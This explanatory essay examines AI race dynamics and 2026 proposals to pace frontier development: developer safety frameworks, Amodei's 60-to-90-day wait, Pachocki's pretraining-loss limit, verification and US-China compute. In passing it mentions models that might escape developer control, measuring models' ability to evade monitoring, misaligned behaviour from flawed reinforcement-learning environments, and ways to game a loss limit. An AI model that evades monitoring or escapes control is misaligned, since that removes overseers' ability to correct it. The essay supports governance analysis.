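Stafford and colleagues also show how safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, with low enmity, both sides always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Above about 20 percent, they can both hold back until they are level, and then use a safer version. A discovery that cut the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. In their model, reducing enmity never raises the risk.

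### Does a delay cost more than the days lost?

An experience curve gives a leading developer another reason to hurry. If it learns by producing, it stops learning when it pauses production, and its rival may gain that experience instead.

Suppose a leader has made 200 units, a follower has made 100, and each sells 10 a month. The leader is ten months ahead. If it stops for three months and its customers wait, the follower reaches 130 and the lead shrinks to seven months. If the customers buy from the follower instead, the follower reaches 160 and the lead shrinks to four months, so a three-month delay shortens the lead by six months.

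An executive who thinks this way will resist even a short delay. The reasoning holds if the company learns mainly by serving customers, what it learns stays private, and rivals can take those customers. It mostly fails when a frontier AI developer delays a release, because the developer can keep experimenting while it holds back the finished model, and some of what rivals learn in the meantime leaks to it.

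A delay can set a developer back by less than the length of the delay. If a developer stops training stronger models but keeps improving its methods, the unused improvements accumulate, and it can catch up quickly when it resumes training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call this effect overhang in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. If algorithmic efficiency improves 6-fold a year, a six-month stop leaves the developer with methods 2.4 times as efficient for its next run. This reduces the commercial loss, but it also means that the stop delays dangerous capabilities by less than six months, and that they may then appear suddenly. Rivals could also steal the unused methods.

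The executive's worry is more justified when a new model would itself speed up research, because leaving it idle slows everything that comes after.

### What developers have promised and done

Since 2023, leading developers have published safety frameworks, which state what safeguards a model needs once it reaches a certain level of danger. Some frameworks make those safeguards depend on what rivals do. Under its October 2024 version, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and make the case for regulation to the US government. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allowed a similar adjustment if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment,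 and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

The reasoning behind these clauses is that once one company has exposed the world to a danger, another company's safeguards prevent little of it. That may be true of a model that helps criminals write malware, because they will use whichever product lets them. The reasoning is less convincing for a model that might escape its developer's control, because each additional model of that kind adds another chance of an accident. If several companies have such clauses, one careless developer can lead them all to loosen their safeguards.

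In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise not to build more dangerous models unless adequate safeguards were ready, arguing that a careful developer that stopped alone would leave the field to less careful ones. According to TIME, Anthropic promised under the new policy to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In the 2013 model, the leader is also the developer best able to put effort into safety. But the highest public score on Epoch AI's index changed hands nine times in three and a half years, so a company could often argue in good faith that it wasn't leading.

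Developers have nevertheless held models back. Scientific American reports that Anthropic declined to release Mythos publicly because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave up sales, but its own staff had the model, so the decision did not slow its research. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's charts from December 2026 also include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Anthropic's best public model. A developer may withhold such a model to test it or to get further ahead with it, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

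A developer gives up more by delaying a training run. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the next. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the news. They had fallen below their initial price the week before, and one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay, but they evidently did not treat it as a disaster.

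Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also objects to Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front so that others copy its safety practices, because this encourages them to race as well. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company in second place can still set an example, though a weaker one.

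### Asking to slow down together

The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is the same trap that the race models describe. The first 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies to sign it included Pachocki, Amodei, Kaplan, and the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines.

In the statement, they asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, so that the world has the option to slow down if it needs to. Meta's Shengjia Zhao commented that this would work only internationally and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

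Amodei's November 2026 proposal is more specific. He wants a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The law would also make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for its own AI research. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

During the wait, researchers could go on working with the previous model. The cost to a developer that waits alone is therefore much smaller than if it stopped all research:

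time lost = length of wait × (1 - research speed with old model / research speed with new model)

If a new model makes research 20 percent faster than the old one did, a 75-day wait sets a developer back 12.5 days, and a six-month lead would absorb the delay from 14 such waits. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the same wait sets the developer back 37.5 days. The wait slows progress most when AI speeds up research most, which is what Amodei wants from it, but that is also when a rival gains most by ignoring the rule.

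The drawbacks of waiting are small, but so is the benefit. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the wait in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Waiting 60 days delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. In his first essay on pacing, Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The model results suggest that the wait alone would not provide that much time, though they come from one model of a very uncertain process.

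### A common limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki instead proposed that developers agree on a limit, defined by pretraining loss combined with other measurements, and not go beyond it until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. The limit would stay in place until they reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning, however long that took.

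OpenAI measures loss as log-perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses among when predicting the next token, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test data reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2 if the logarithms are natural.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects the change is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little test data.

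Kaplan welcomed the publication and shared Anthropic's own curve, but objected to using loss as the basis for a limit. Loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's in-house capability scores:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
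| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equal in loss but 22 points apart in capability, a gap equal to about 19 months of progress at the frontier's average speed since 2024. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The Claude Sonnet models show the same pattern on a smaller scale.

Kaplan also argued that developers could get around a limit very easily. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) explains that changes to training could make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily spot that trick but might miss a subtler one.

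Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry more risk of misaligned behavior. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds a point from Anthropic's reply, that developers could use the time to find better ways to train, which resembles the overhang argument.

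Companies can't compare their losses directly, because they measure them on different data and divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 117. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.65. The second company would appear to have crossed Pachocki's line while the first still appeared far from it.

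This problem seems the easiest to solve, because an outside body could test all models on the same secret text and divide the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. The gap between loss and capability is more serious, but Pachocki had acknowledged it and never proposed using loss alone. Kaplan wants to add measures of overall capability after training, ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues still favor a limit on loss as a start, though they fear that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

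### Who would gain from a slower race?

Critics suspect that leading companies would write the rules to suit themselves, a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for the race to slow down.

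The design of a rule affects which companies benefit. Suppose a leader is six months ahead, and both companies must stop at the same level of capability. The leader stops first, and the follower catches up six months later. If both must instead wait the same length of time before using each new model for research, the gap stays about the same. Rules that require expensive audits favor large companies over newcomers. A leader that wanted to protect its position would therefore prefer waits and audits to a limit on capability. Waits and audits are both prominent in Amodei's plan.

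Other parts of Amodei's plan fit that suspicion less well. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he says obeying a federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite on both. This doesn't settle his motives, but legislators can limit the danger by deciding the rules themselves and having independent evaluators apply them.

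People who doubt that AI developers can slow down for safety most often cite China. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that there was no chance of a slowdown even without China, because Elon Musk would never agree. That September, Musk responded favorably to Amodei's proposal, though it is much easier to support a proposal than to delay development.

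Rivals can keep an agreement without trusting each other if each would lose by breaking it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes such a pact, in which the follower gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of winning are high, the pact works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too wide nor too narrow. American policy currently offers China little such sharing, since it aims to limit both the chips and the knowledge that Chinese developers can get.

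### Could anyone check?

An agreement needs inspectors who can detect violations, which is harder when models take less computation to train. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish added that many took far fewer.

If a chip equivalent to Nvidia's H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a developer could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days with about 32,000 such chips. That is 2 percent of the computing capacity at the largest known AI data center. If efficiency improves 6-fold in a year, reaching the same capability would then take about 5,400 chips. An inspector who only counted chips or measured electricity could easily miss such a run among a company's other work.

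The research behind a model is harder to hide than the final training run. OpenAI's final training runs used about a tenth of its research compute in 2024. At that ratio, a company that secretly developed its own methods would need about 320,000 chips, rather than 32,000 for the final run alone. A limit on total research compute would therefore be easier to check than a limit on single runs, except when a follower uses other people's methods.

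Checking a limit on a model's loss or capability requires access to the company itself. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model further to bring out abilities its developer might have hidden. Inspectors inside American companies could do this, and Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. China and the United States would find it much harder to accept each other's inspectors, because the same access would reveal methods each wants to keep secret.

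Inspectors also need to know what they are enforcing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents attack plans that nobody has made and supporters promise benefits that might never appear. He still expects governments to try pacing at some point, and fears they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

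### Can the United States afford it?

Parrack, at Forethought, argues that the US could slow down even without China's cooperation, because its real advantage over China is a lead of several years in compute rather than a lead of a few months in research. In this view, slower research would leave the compute lead intact, and American developers could move some compute from research to serving customers, security and safety.

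The argument depends on what the remaining compute could do. Parrack puts the American compute advantage over China at nine to one. With equally good models, the US could run about nine times as many AI workers as China, including several defenders for every Chinese attacker. Parrack calculates that if China spent half of its compute on research, an American developer could match that amount and the US would still have 17 times as much compute as China for everything else.

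The figure of 17 includes the research of only one American company. If China has one unit of compute and the US has nine, China uses half a unit for research and has half left. If one American developer matches that research, the US has 8.5 units left, or 17 times as much as China. If five American developers each match it, the US has 6.5 units left, which is still 13 times as much. But if the five shared the nine units equally, each would use 28 percent of its compute to match China's research.

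Greater numbers may also matter less than Parrack assumes. Nine AI workers can replace one better one at answering customers' questions, but all nine may miss a flaw in a defense that the better one would find. If China got ahead in research while the US slowed down, the assumption that both countries have equally good models would fail when it mattered most. The advantage also depends on export controls. If China doubled its compute while America's stayed the same, the ratio would fall from 9 to 4.5. Leaked methods and stolen models would help China get more out of its chips, though Parrack argues that a slower pace would give American developers time to improve their security.

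Parrack assumes that slowing down would make AI safer, but that depends on how developers use the time. Shifting compute from research to serving customers doesn't by itself make anyone safer, and a company can shift it back within days.

Even if all of Parrack's figures are right, they show only that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. An American developer that slows down alone still risks losing its place to another American developer with similar chips, so it would need either a law that binds them all or a lead large enough to keep it ahead while it slows down.
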